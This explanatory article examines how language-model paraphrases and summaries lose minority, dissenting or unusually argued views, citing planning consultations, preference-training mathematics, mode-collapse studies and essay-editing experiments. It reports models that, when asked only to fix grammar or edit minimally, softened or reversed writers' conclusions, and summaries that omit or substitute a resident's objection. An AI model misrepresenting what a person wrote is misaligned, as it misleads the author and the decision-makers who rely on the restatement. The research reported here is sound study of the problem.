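# How AI paraphrases and summaries change unusual and minority viewpoints

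## What can be lost when AI restates a view

AI restatement means using a language model to lightly edit, paraphrase or summarise a person's text while trying to keep its meaning. People use it to polish their own drafts, and institutions use it to process what others send them. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service of two English councils, receives about 9,500 comments from some 3,000 people and organisations each time it consults on a local plan, which sets out what will be built in an area and where. According to the Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*, an AI tool called PlanAI now summarises each submission and writes a report on all of them. Planning officers still read every comment, but anyone else who wants to know what residents thought will probably read the report.

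An AI summary can be accurate in every sentence and still give a false picture of what people think. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, points out that a fluent summary with no invented facts can exclude minority views and soften dissent, and would still pass the usual checks on AI output. Restatement can also cause homogenization, in which a whole set of texts becomes more alike in wording, arguments or positions.

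### How a language model rewrites and summarizes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, and it learns the patterns of that writing as a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that has trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry to recognise new poems in the style and produce more.

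When someone asks a language model to edit a draft, it usually writes the whole text out again, whereas a human copy-editor changes some words and leaves the rest alone. The model generates even the sentences that come back unchanged, so both the draft and the patterns it learned in training influence every word. Summaries allow more freedom. Older "extractive" systems copied selected sentences from the source, but language models mostly write "abstractive" summaries, which contain words that appear nowhere in the source. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, note that this makes it hard to attribute a given sentence to anyone in particular.

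Most models go through preference training, which pushes them toward answers that human raters score highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for summaries. Paid raters read Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and picked the better summary in each pair. The researchers used about 64,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that estimates, as a single number, how much people would prefer a given text. They then adjusted the summarizer to write summaries that scored highly. They defined quality as how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read the post itself. This is a sensible test for one post by one author, but it does not address how to divide a summary among thousands of authors who disagree.

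### Embeddings, stance labels and LLM judges

Comparing thousands of comments with a summary by hand is too expensive, so researchers use software. The most common tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. If the embedding of a sentence in the summary is close to that of a resident's comment, researchers treat this as evidence that the summary covers the comment.

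Embedding similarity, however, depends heavily on topic and wording. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, took a comment arguing that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. They changed it to say that the thing should be illegal because religion does have a place, and left the other words alone. A standard embedding model scored this reversed comment as more similar to the original (0.87) than a comment that agreed with the original in different words (0.82). Simple negation causes the same problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that about half the time, embedding models placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to a sentence that human raters had judged fairly similar in meaning.

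When AI restates a view, it can lose the stance, meaning which side of a question the text takes and how strongly. A stance label records this separately from the topic. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) labels each argument as supporting or attacking a claim. An argument about the right claim but on the wrong side counts as a "hard negative", a wrong answer that looks right. Labels with only two values don't record strength, so a furious objection and a mild one get the same label.

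An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores texts in place of a person. Mahajan used one to name groups of similar consultation responses, based on the ten most central responses in each group. Judges are cheap and quick, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that their ratings of opinion summaries agree only weakly with people's ratings.

### Rare, dissenting and oddly argued views

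Three different things go by the name of "minority opinion", and a restatement can treat them quite differently.

A minority view is one that only a small share of the people concerned support. It need not oppose anything. For example, one resident out of 3,000 might welcome a plan for new houses and make a request nobody else makes, that the streets be named after the fields they replace. Researchers usually identify minority views by counting how many people hold them, though *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked participants whether they considered their own opinion a minority one.

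Dissent is opposition to the majority, or to the plan or institution under discussion. Dissent of the second kind can be very common. In 2025 the UK government consulted on whether AI developers should need a licence to train on copyright works. It preferred a copyright exception that owners could opt out of. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that 3% of those who answered through the online survey backed this option, while 88% wanted licences in all cases. Officials read every response without AI. Dissent was less common in Mahajan's material, but among 2,496 responses on education to Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, the largest of nine groups, with 387 people, opposed AI in society.

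An objection can be widely held. *The Summary Drops the Dissent* (Safahi, 2026), an essay on AI notes of business meetings, calls the objection "rare by definition". That is a fair description of a meeting where one person has doubts and the rest do not, but the copyright consultation refutes it as a general rule. If a summary plays down a view that 88% of people hold, the summary can't be defended by saying that few people hold it.

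A summary can also lose an unusual reason for a common view. Hundreds of people may object to houses on a field, nearly all of them because of traffic, while one objects because the houses would block the sound of a river. This person is in the majority if only positions are counted, so the reason can disappear without changing any total. The term "unusual viewpoint" therefore has to cover rare reasons as well as rare positions.

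### Four kinds of loss in one objection

The full text of the river objection shows how AI can change a view when restating it for a reader. The text and the place are invented.

> I object to the houses on Mill Field. I lost my sight eleven years ago and I still walk to the surgery on my own, keeping the noise of the weir on my left. If you build a terrace between the path and the river, I won't hear the weir, and I'll have no way of knowing where I am on the path.

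| Loss | What the reader gets | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Residents objected to the Mill Field site because of traffic, flooding and the loss of green space." | The weir is gone. |
| Softening | "A blind resident who walks by the sound of the weir asks the council to consider how houses on Mill Field might affect it." | A refusal has become a request. |
| Substitution | "A blind resident objects to houses on Mill Field because extra traffic would make the walk to the surgery dangerous." | A familiar argument stands where the unfamiliar one was. |
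| Loss of voice | "The council should not build on Mill Field, because a terrace would block the sound of the weir, which people with sight loss can use to navigate." | Claim, reason and force survive. The person and the wording do not. |

The four changes have different practical consequences. After the omission, the council still counts the objection but doesn't know that the weir matters to anyone. It can satisfy the softened version by considering the matter and then building. Substitution is probably the hardest of the four to catch from the output alone, because the sentence is complete and plausible. A planner could respond with a pedestrian crossing and consider the problem solved, but the weir would still go quiet. Loss of voice weakens the evidence, though it looks the mildest and some writers would welcome the tidier sentence. It replaces eleven years of one person's walks with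 a general remark about what people with sight loss "can" do, and the planner no longer has a specific person to ask.

Language models make similar changes when they edit real essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons and that perhaps America was not ready. A model told to correct only the grammar changed this to say that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The student had not said that the advantages were there to be gained. Another model, asked to expand a paragraph, dropped the writer's comparison with the film *Back to the Future* and added a phrase about futuristic fiction becoming "a tangible reality".

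The person who wrote the original is best placed to notice such changes. Greater Cambridge shows respondents the AI summary of their comment as they submit it and lets them amend it, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post on the digital blog of the UK's housing and local government ministry. Whoever wrote the weir objection can then correct softening, substitution or loss of voice in the individual summary. This check does not prevent the tool from omitting the objection from the overall report, which it writes later from everyone's comments.

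### Space by numbers, or a mention for every position

A summary isn't faulty just because it leaves something out. The official summaries that Mahajan examined had six sentences each, for well over two thousand responses, so they could not have included everything. Despite the worry about lost dissent, Safahi grants that a summary is usually meant to cut rare things. People who summarize by hand leave groups out too. Zhang and colleagues found that human-written summaries also did badly on their measures of fairness. A reader therefore needs some standard for what a summary should include before calling an omission wrong.

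One standard, which Zhang and colleagues call "ratio fairness", gives each position space in proportion to how many people hold it. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) applies this strictly, so a summary that splits its space evenly counts as unfair if 70% of the input comes from one political side and 30% from the other. The other standard requires a summary to at least mention every distinct position, however few people hold it. This is weaker than requiring equal space, which Zhang and colleagues define separately as "equal fairness".

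Suppose 100 people respond to a plan, with 90 taking position A, 7 taking B and 3 taking C, and the summary has ten sentences. Exact proportion would give A nine sentences, B 0.7 and C 0.3. If each sentence covers only one position, the summary cannot match these proportions.

| Sentences for A, B and C | Share of text in the wrong place, by proportion | Every position mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 0 | 3% | No |
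| 8, 1, 1 | 10% | Yes |
| 10, 0, 0 | 10% | No |

The most proportional summary leaves out C. More awkwardly, the last two summaries are equally bad by the proportional standard, although one reports all three positions and the other reports only the majority's. But a supporter of A could fairly complain that the summary with a sentence for every position gives three people a tenth of the text, more than three times their share.

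Some voting rules guarantee representation only to groups above a certain size. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes one such rule, "justified representation", under which every large enough group of like-minded people must have an opinion it approves of among those selected. A group is usually considered large enough if its size is at least the number of people divided by the number of places on the list. With 100 people and ten places, a group needs ten members, so neither B nor C has a guarantee. C would get one only if the list had at least 34 places.

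Responses to the copyright consultation were close to this split, at 88%, 7% and 3%, with the small remainder backing a broader exception or stating no preference. A ten-sentence summary in strict proportion would have left out the 3%, who backed the option the government preferred.

The right standard depends on what the reader will do with the summary. Someone who wants to know how opinion divides needs the summary to keep views in proportion. English planning law puts reasons ahead of numbers, at least for individual applications. Under the government's guidance, *Determining a planning application*, local opposition or support is no ground for a decision unless it rests on valid planning reasons, and Reading Borough Council's *How to submit your comments* tells residents that the volume of opposition does not count in itself. The *Commenter's Checklist* for people responding to proposed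 US federal regulations likewise states, "The comment process is not a vote". When a decision depends on reasons, ninety copies of one letter add little to the first, and a summary that drops the three people with a different reason may omit the point that would have changed the decision.

A list of positions without counts misleads because a view held by three people looks as common as one held by ninety. Councils had this problem with PlanAI. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), some of the tool's thematic reports at first did not show which issues had drawn many responses and which had drawn few, and the tool needed adjusting.

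A rule that the summary must mention every position could still leave out the blind resident's point about the weir. If the resident is one of the 90 people who object to Mill Field, a single sentence about traffic would cover position A and satisfy the rule. To guarantee that the weir is mentioned, the rule would have to require every distinct reason, and 90 objectors can easily give more reasons than fit in ten sentences.

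## Why language models favor typical arguments

According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), the first stage of training, next-token prediction, produces a model that matches the distribution of its training text. Suppose that 70% of the objections to housing in that text mention traffic, and 1% mention a sound the objector wants to preserve. A model that has learned this distribution well should complete "I object because" with traffic about seventy times as often as with the sound.

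So after the first stage, the model can still produce the rare argument, but with low probability. Someone who asks for a summary or a polished draft usually gets only one output, which will probably contain the common argument. Users can also set a model to pick the most probable token at every step, and then the 1% continuation never appears.

### How preference training sharpens the odds

Developers call the model at this point a base model. The next stage is preference training. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the people whose choices train the reward model. Psychologists have found that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If raters do the same, they will prefer the more familiar-sounding of two equally good answers, which is called typicality bias.

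To work out what the bias does to a model, the paper writes the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α sets how much typicality counts. If α is zero, raters respond only to quality. (The paper also has a noise term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels out.)

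Training then looks for the model π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the base. Without the penalty, a model could get the highest possible score by always giving the top-scoring answer.

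This problem has an exact solution. Multiply the base probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With the reward above, the typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The solution already contains one factor of π_ref, so the result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Whenever α is above zero, the power is above 1, which widens the gaps between those probabilities.

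A base model might give three equally good arguments probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, each probability is raised to the power of 2, which gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.54, and dividing each by that total gives new shares of about 91%, 7% and 2%.

| Argument | Base model | Power 2 (α = β) | Power 3 (α = 2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| Less typical | 20% | 7% | 2% |
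| Least typical | 10% | 2% | 0.3% |

The third argument starts with one-seventh of the first argument's probability. Squaring the probabilities reduces that ratio to one forty-ninth, even though nobody in this example thinks the third argument is worse than the first.

The example treats each argument as a single text, but people can word the same argument in many ways. Suppose the 70% argument came in seventy wordings with a probability of 1% each, while the 10% argument had only one wording. Squaring the probability of each wording and adding the results would give 0.007 for the common argument and 0.010 for the rare one, putting the rare argument ahead. The derivation therefore shows that training favors typical text, and that it favors common arguments only to the extent that they also come in typical wording.

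Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. Answers with the same correctness rating can also differ in quality. A clearer answer might be both more probable and more helpful, in which case the estimated effect of typicality would include the effect of clarity.

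In other preference datasets, raters chose the more probable answer 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This tilt is modest, but the formula divides α by β, so a small β, meaning a weak penalty, can turn it into a large one.

### Majorities among raters, and the stage where variety falls

Models may also favor typical arguments for reasons other than typicality bias. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the KL penalty itself makes models overweight majority opinions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out that training can amplify a small gap in reward, such as one caused by a slight majority among raters.

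The same solution shows how this could work. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the base model gives both the same probability. A standard reward model would score A higher by the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. With β at 1, the trained model would produce A 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β at 0.1, it would produce A 88% of the time. Typicality plays no part in this increase, since the two answers are equally typical.

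The penalty also doesn't help rare answers. If every answer earns the same reward, the solution keeps the base model's proportions, so an answer that dominated before training still dominates afterward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches the related conclusion that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the objective tends to specify a target that concentrates probability. "Mode collapse" means output that bunches around a few answers. These explanations can all be true, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues present theirs as an addition to the algorithmic ones.

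Language models lose variety at more than one stage of training. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested OLMo-2, whose developers released versions from every stage of its training. They asked each version to draw answers at random in stated proportions, and measured the share of probability that was misplaced. This error was 0.24 for the base model, and rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after final reinforcement learning. Extra training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5.

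Training data matters as well as method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from the later Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's in a chat also make open-ended answers more alike, even at settings that add a lot of randomness.

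Language models tend to favor typical arguments, but this isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied output than the data they should match, and that further training can correct both too little and too much variety. Researchers therefore need to measure how strong the tendency is in a given model.

### Describing a range without producing it

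A trained model can often describe a range of answers it doesn't produce. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and called it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they reversed the proportions, it switched to B, so the instruction had an effect. The model gave 70% and 30% when they asked it to state the distribution in a single call.

GPT-4o also favored particular answers when the researchers asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Raising the randomness setting would not have solved this. For some targets, the model favored one answer so heavily that recovering a 70/30 split would have needed a setting of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

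The 70/30 test is a little unfair, because the prompt contains the distribution and the model only has to repeat it. A test with 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys is more informative, because its prompts did not contain the answers. The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe an imaginary respondent, ask the model to answer as that person, and repeat with many respondents. For 57% of respondent-question pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 repeats. The pooled answers misplaced 46% of the probability compared with the real survey. Asking the model once for the whole distribution, without imaginary respondents, reduced that to 22%.

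Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, asks a model for, say, five answers together with the probability of each. They argue that a model that has collapsed toward typical answers still gives the most typical response to a prompt, but when the prompt requests a distribution, that response is a range of answers. Models kept naming California and Texas when asked directly for a US state, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, although *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it about as good as asking for many answers.

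Models can therefore often still give less common answers after training, but ordinary requests don't elicit them. This affects paraphrases and summaries because people normally ask for a single summary or a single improved version of a paragraph, and such requests return the most typical response.

### Similar answers from different models

If each model had its own favorite answers, readers who used different models would still see some variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. They collected about 26,000 requests and used 100 in the main experiment, generating 50 responses to each from every model. The paper gives details for 25 models.

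Responses from a single model were very similar, with an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Some shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, while a smaller group of answers used weaving.

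Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. The original paper gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low. Its current version presents that figure only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and embeddings reflect both.

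Some of the effect survived the reanalysis, with pairs in the original study passing 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The reanalysis also confirms that the river metaphor dominates, appearing in 80.5% of 750 new responses from 15 models and 90.2% of a set of the original responses. The remaining answers used many other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, though many of these came from responses that offered several metaphors. Time also drew some of the least varied responses of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither study collected answers from people, so neither shows how much more alike the models' answers are than human writers' would be.

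### Argument Collapse

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compare essays by language models with essays by people. They took 195 debates from the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, with 1,039 short essays by invited contributors, and 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, with 448 longer replies. They left out debates whose answers change quickly with events. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

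A further model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay and judged how far each pair of arguments in a debate overlapped. An argument is unique if it has no substantial overlap with any other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the rate for samples of equal size:

U_m(G) = (1/n) × Σ_i [ C(n − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1) ]

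Here n is the number of arguments in group G, m is the sample size, d_i is the number of arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is each argument's score, the chance that a sample containing the argument contains none of its matches. With nine arguments and samples of five, an argument with no match scores 1, and an argument with one match scores 35/70, or 0.5, because half of the samples that contain it leave out its match. The unique rate is the average of these scores.

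| | Human writers | Models, given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar case. Another wrote that religious purification rituals are a search for the sacred and that psychology alone can't explain them. The models' usual arguments were not strange or wrong, and 77% of those in the *New York Times* debates overlapped with something a human had written. On yes-or-no questions, 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of the human ones.

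The 3.4% figure shows that different models' typical answers nearly always coincide. It does not mean that 96.6% of all AI essays are duplicates. For each debate, the researchers reduced all of a model's essays to one representative argument, then compared the five representatives with each other. This removed the variation within each model, while they counted every human writer separately.

The researchers also told each model to write a set of essays that varied as widely as possible. This increased variety, with unique rates from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. But much of the new variety came from arguments unlike those people had made, and each model found only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models found 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. In a debate about overcrowded national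 parks, one person proposed higher entrance fees to thin the crowds and pay for repairs, and none of the models did. Part of the gap may come from the counting, since the labeling model has more versions to match when several people have stated an argument.

The supporting arguments bear more directly on restatement, since an unusual viewpoint is often a rare reason for a common position. Kim and colleagues compared these arguments in 16 *New York Times* debates where several humans and all five models had reached the same main argument. People supported it with particular cases, such as Hurricane Sandy, or particular measures, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. Models leaned toward general principles and phrases like "Research indicates". Even when each model was given a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymous biography, and wrote an essay from that person's point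 of view, only 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique across different writers.

The measured size of these gaps depends on what counts as a match. If only equivalent supporting arguments count, the unique rates rise to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models. The rate for people is still higher, by 34 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues then tested six evaluators that developers use to train and compare models: two reward models trained on general human preferences, two widely used LLM-judge procedures, an LLM judge of argument quality, and a reward model for creative writing. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument someone else had also made with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators favored the shared arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates for human-written essays and 62% to 72% for AI-written ones. All but the lowest of these results were statistically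 significant. The two reward models trained on general preferences still favored shared arguments when they were given only the extracted argument, so the surrounding prose can't fully explain the preference.

This result partly fills a gap left by the typicality-bias derivation, which concerns the wording of texts, because here the evaluators favored common arguments. The test did not control for quality, so the common arguments may have been better answers to the question, which would justify part of the preference. Either way, a developer who trains a model against such an evaluator will push it toward common arguments.

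The human contributors were unusual too, because many were experts and all were invited by editors, who want debate participants to disagree. Ordinary residents commenting on a housing plan probably repeat each other much more, so 65.3% is not a benchmark for a public consultation. The study also used a model to judge whether two arguments substantially overlapped, although that model agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of 100 test pairs. Some of the older debates may have been in the models' training data, but the gap was still 84.0% to 35.6% in six recent *Boston Review* forums, where this was less likely.

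The most important limit of *Argument Collapse* is that the models wrote their essays from scratch. The paper shows which arguments models tend to produce, but not what they do to an argument in a text they paraphrase or summarize. A model that doesn't propose higher entrance fees in its own essay might still reproduce the idea accurately when given a paragraph about it.

### Guessing what an author meant

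Having the author's words should help a great deal, but words can be ambiguous, and anyone restating them has to choose a meaning. Suppose a resident sends the council one sentence: "I'd be lost on that path without the weir." Most readers would take this as affection for the river, but a few might realize that the writer finds the way by the sound of the weir.

Suppose that before reading the sentence closely, a reader gives the second meaning a 5% chance, because very few people navigate by a weir. The words "on that path" fit this meaning better. Say that someone who meant it would be five times as likely to write this sentence as someone who was merely fond of the river. The probability of the unusual reading is then

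(0.05 × 5) / (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.25 / 1.20 ≈ 21%

The evidence clearly favors the unusual reading, but the familiar one is still almost four times as likely. This example illustrates how guessing works under uncertainty and does not show what happens inside a language model.

The guess is also reasonable. If the numbers are right, a reader who always chose the familiar meaning would be correct 79% of the time, but every mistake would misrepresent someone who meant something unusual. A restatement also hides the doubt, because it will normally say that the resident loves the river without mentioning the 21% chance that the resident meant something else.

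A second, independent clue of the same strength in the text would raise the probability of the unusual reading from 21% to 57%. The full objection to Mill Field mentions loss of sight, walking alone and the noise of the weir on the left, which together make the familiar reading very unlikely. By this reasoning, an unusual point is most likely to be misread in a short comment that assumes the reader will understand.

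Preference training might also make a model worse at recognizing a view that training disfavored. Dierking and colleagues tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each offering two actions that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three models toward one side or the other. The models soon chose the trained side in most of their ordinary answers, and instructions to answer from the opposite side became less and less effective.

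The researchers then described one of the two values and asked the models which answer expressed it. The models had also become worse at this. In most cases where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also could not match the answers to the values, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Further training on the matching task alone restored much of the lost ability to answer from either side.

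These models were deliberately trained on one-sided data, whereas developers of public models train for many aims at once, so the size of the effect won't transfer directly to public models. The damage also appeared later in training when models answered in their own words. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in free text, until further training weakened that ability too.

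## Rewriting one person's text

Most of the evidence so far concerns text that models wrote from scratch. Two research groups have tested what happens when a model helps a person write what they want to say. Abdulhai and colleagues, whose edited student essays appeared earlier, compared writing with and without AI help and found that heavy AI use went with more neutral essays. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of readers how they perceived the writers, and found that AI made writers seem more extreme.

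### A trial with 100 writers

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 either didn't use it or used it lightly, mostly for information or comments, and 27 had it write much of the essay. The researchers made this split before analyzing the essays, based on each writer's estimate of how much the model had written, which they checked against the chat records.

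An LLM judge then labeled each essay as arguing for, arguing against or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 51% of heavy users would have. The heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

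Access to the model was assigned at random, but people chose whether to use it heavily. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more inclined to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem, but it would have diluted any effect of heavy use.

The chat records raise another doubt, because two heavy users never gave the model a text to restate. One asked for ideas, got a list of ten, and then requested an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't make them happy. The finished essay was neutral, as was the user's instruction. The other asked for an "objective" opening, then a more subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both, and finally a conclusion, in which the model called the relationship between money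 and happiness "multifaceted". These essays therefore show what a model writes when someone has not yet committed to an answer.

Light users' essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. One light user pasted in a finished draft arguing that money does not bring happiness, received praise and some further points, and kept the original argument. Asking for comments may therefore be safer than asking for text, though the light users also chose their own group, which could explain the result.

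### Edits to 86 essays

The same researchers' editing experiment is closer to restatement, because every model started with a person's essay. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and are described in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). After reading the same article about self-driving cars, 86 people, mostly university students, each wrote an opinion piece for a local newspaper, with instructions to take a clear position. A few days later, each writer received personal comments from an expert and revised the essay, so the collection also shows what writers changed without AI.

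Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five instructions, ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas. They ran these with and without the expert's comments, then compared the embeddings of each essay before and after revision. The writers' own revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models moved them further, mostly in one shared direction, into an area that contained no human-written essays. Claude Haiku moved them least.

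Some of this shift may reflect wording alone. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the essay writers changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than about 5%. A shift in the embedding therefore doesn't prove that the argument changed. Abdulhai and colleagues did find changed conclusions, and they describe the essays' shared direction as support for self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples, not on counting the essays that changed sides.

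They also report that the shift persisted when they asked for only minimal or grammatical changes. But the "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, not to edit it lightly. By one embedding measure, these rewrites moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.31 when the prompt included the expert's comments, close to the 0.20 to 0.38 for expansions.

When asked to correct grammar and given only the essay, Gemini shifted the essays by 0.012 and GPT-5 mini by 0.013 on a second embedding measure, whose numbers are not comparable with those from the first. Adding the expert's comments to the prompt made the shifts about three times as large, at 0.033 and 0.042. Many of those comments concerned the argument, so the models had some reason to change it. A writer who wants only the grammar corrected is better off leaving other feedback out of the prompt.

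One essay shows how the edits could change a writer's stance. The writer opposed self-driving cars outright, and opened by joking that not having to pay attention is cool but dying because of a computer's mistake is not. The table paraphrases each version's ending.

| Version | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| First draft | Self-driving cars will do society more harm than good. They are dangerous and cost too much, so people should improve ordinary cars and teach drivers better. |
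| Writer's own revision | Unchanged. |
| GPT-5 mini, grammar | Self-driving cars will probably do more harm than good in the near term. Ordinary cars should come first, while careful testing of self-driving ones continues. |
| GPT-5 mini, "minimal" | Self-driving cars involve serious trade-offs, with real benefits for some people and new risks. It would be wiser to improve ordinary cars than to rush. |
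| GPT-5 mini, general revision | The risks outweigh the advantages, and governments and companies should slow down. |

The grammar edit softened the text by turning a lasting objection into a temporary one, and the "minimal" edit softened it by dropping the verdict. The general revision kept the verdict even though it gave the model the most freedom, so a narrower instruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful result.

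Authors change their own positions too. Another writer, whose essay began with a car crash that injured a roommate's friends, was at first only wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. After the expert's comments, the writer opposed popularizing them at all and added that they would destroy jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft instead supported their continued development and careful introduction, and dropped the writer's remark that driving is calming and enjoyable. The writer's own revision changed the stance at least as much as the model's did, but the writer was entitled to change it.

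Both experiments used only smaller, cheaper models from their developers' ranges. Stronger models may follow a grammar-only instruction more closely, but neither experiment tested them.

### What readers concluded about the writers

Röttger and colleagues used larger models and far more people. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each responded to three political statements, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph alone. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly very slightly.

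Another 10,017 people, who did not know that AI might be involved, rated the paragraphs and guessed the writers' characteristics, using 29 measures in all. Follow-up studies brought the totals to 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI version.

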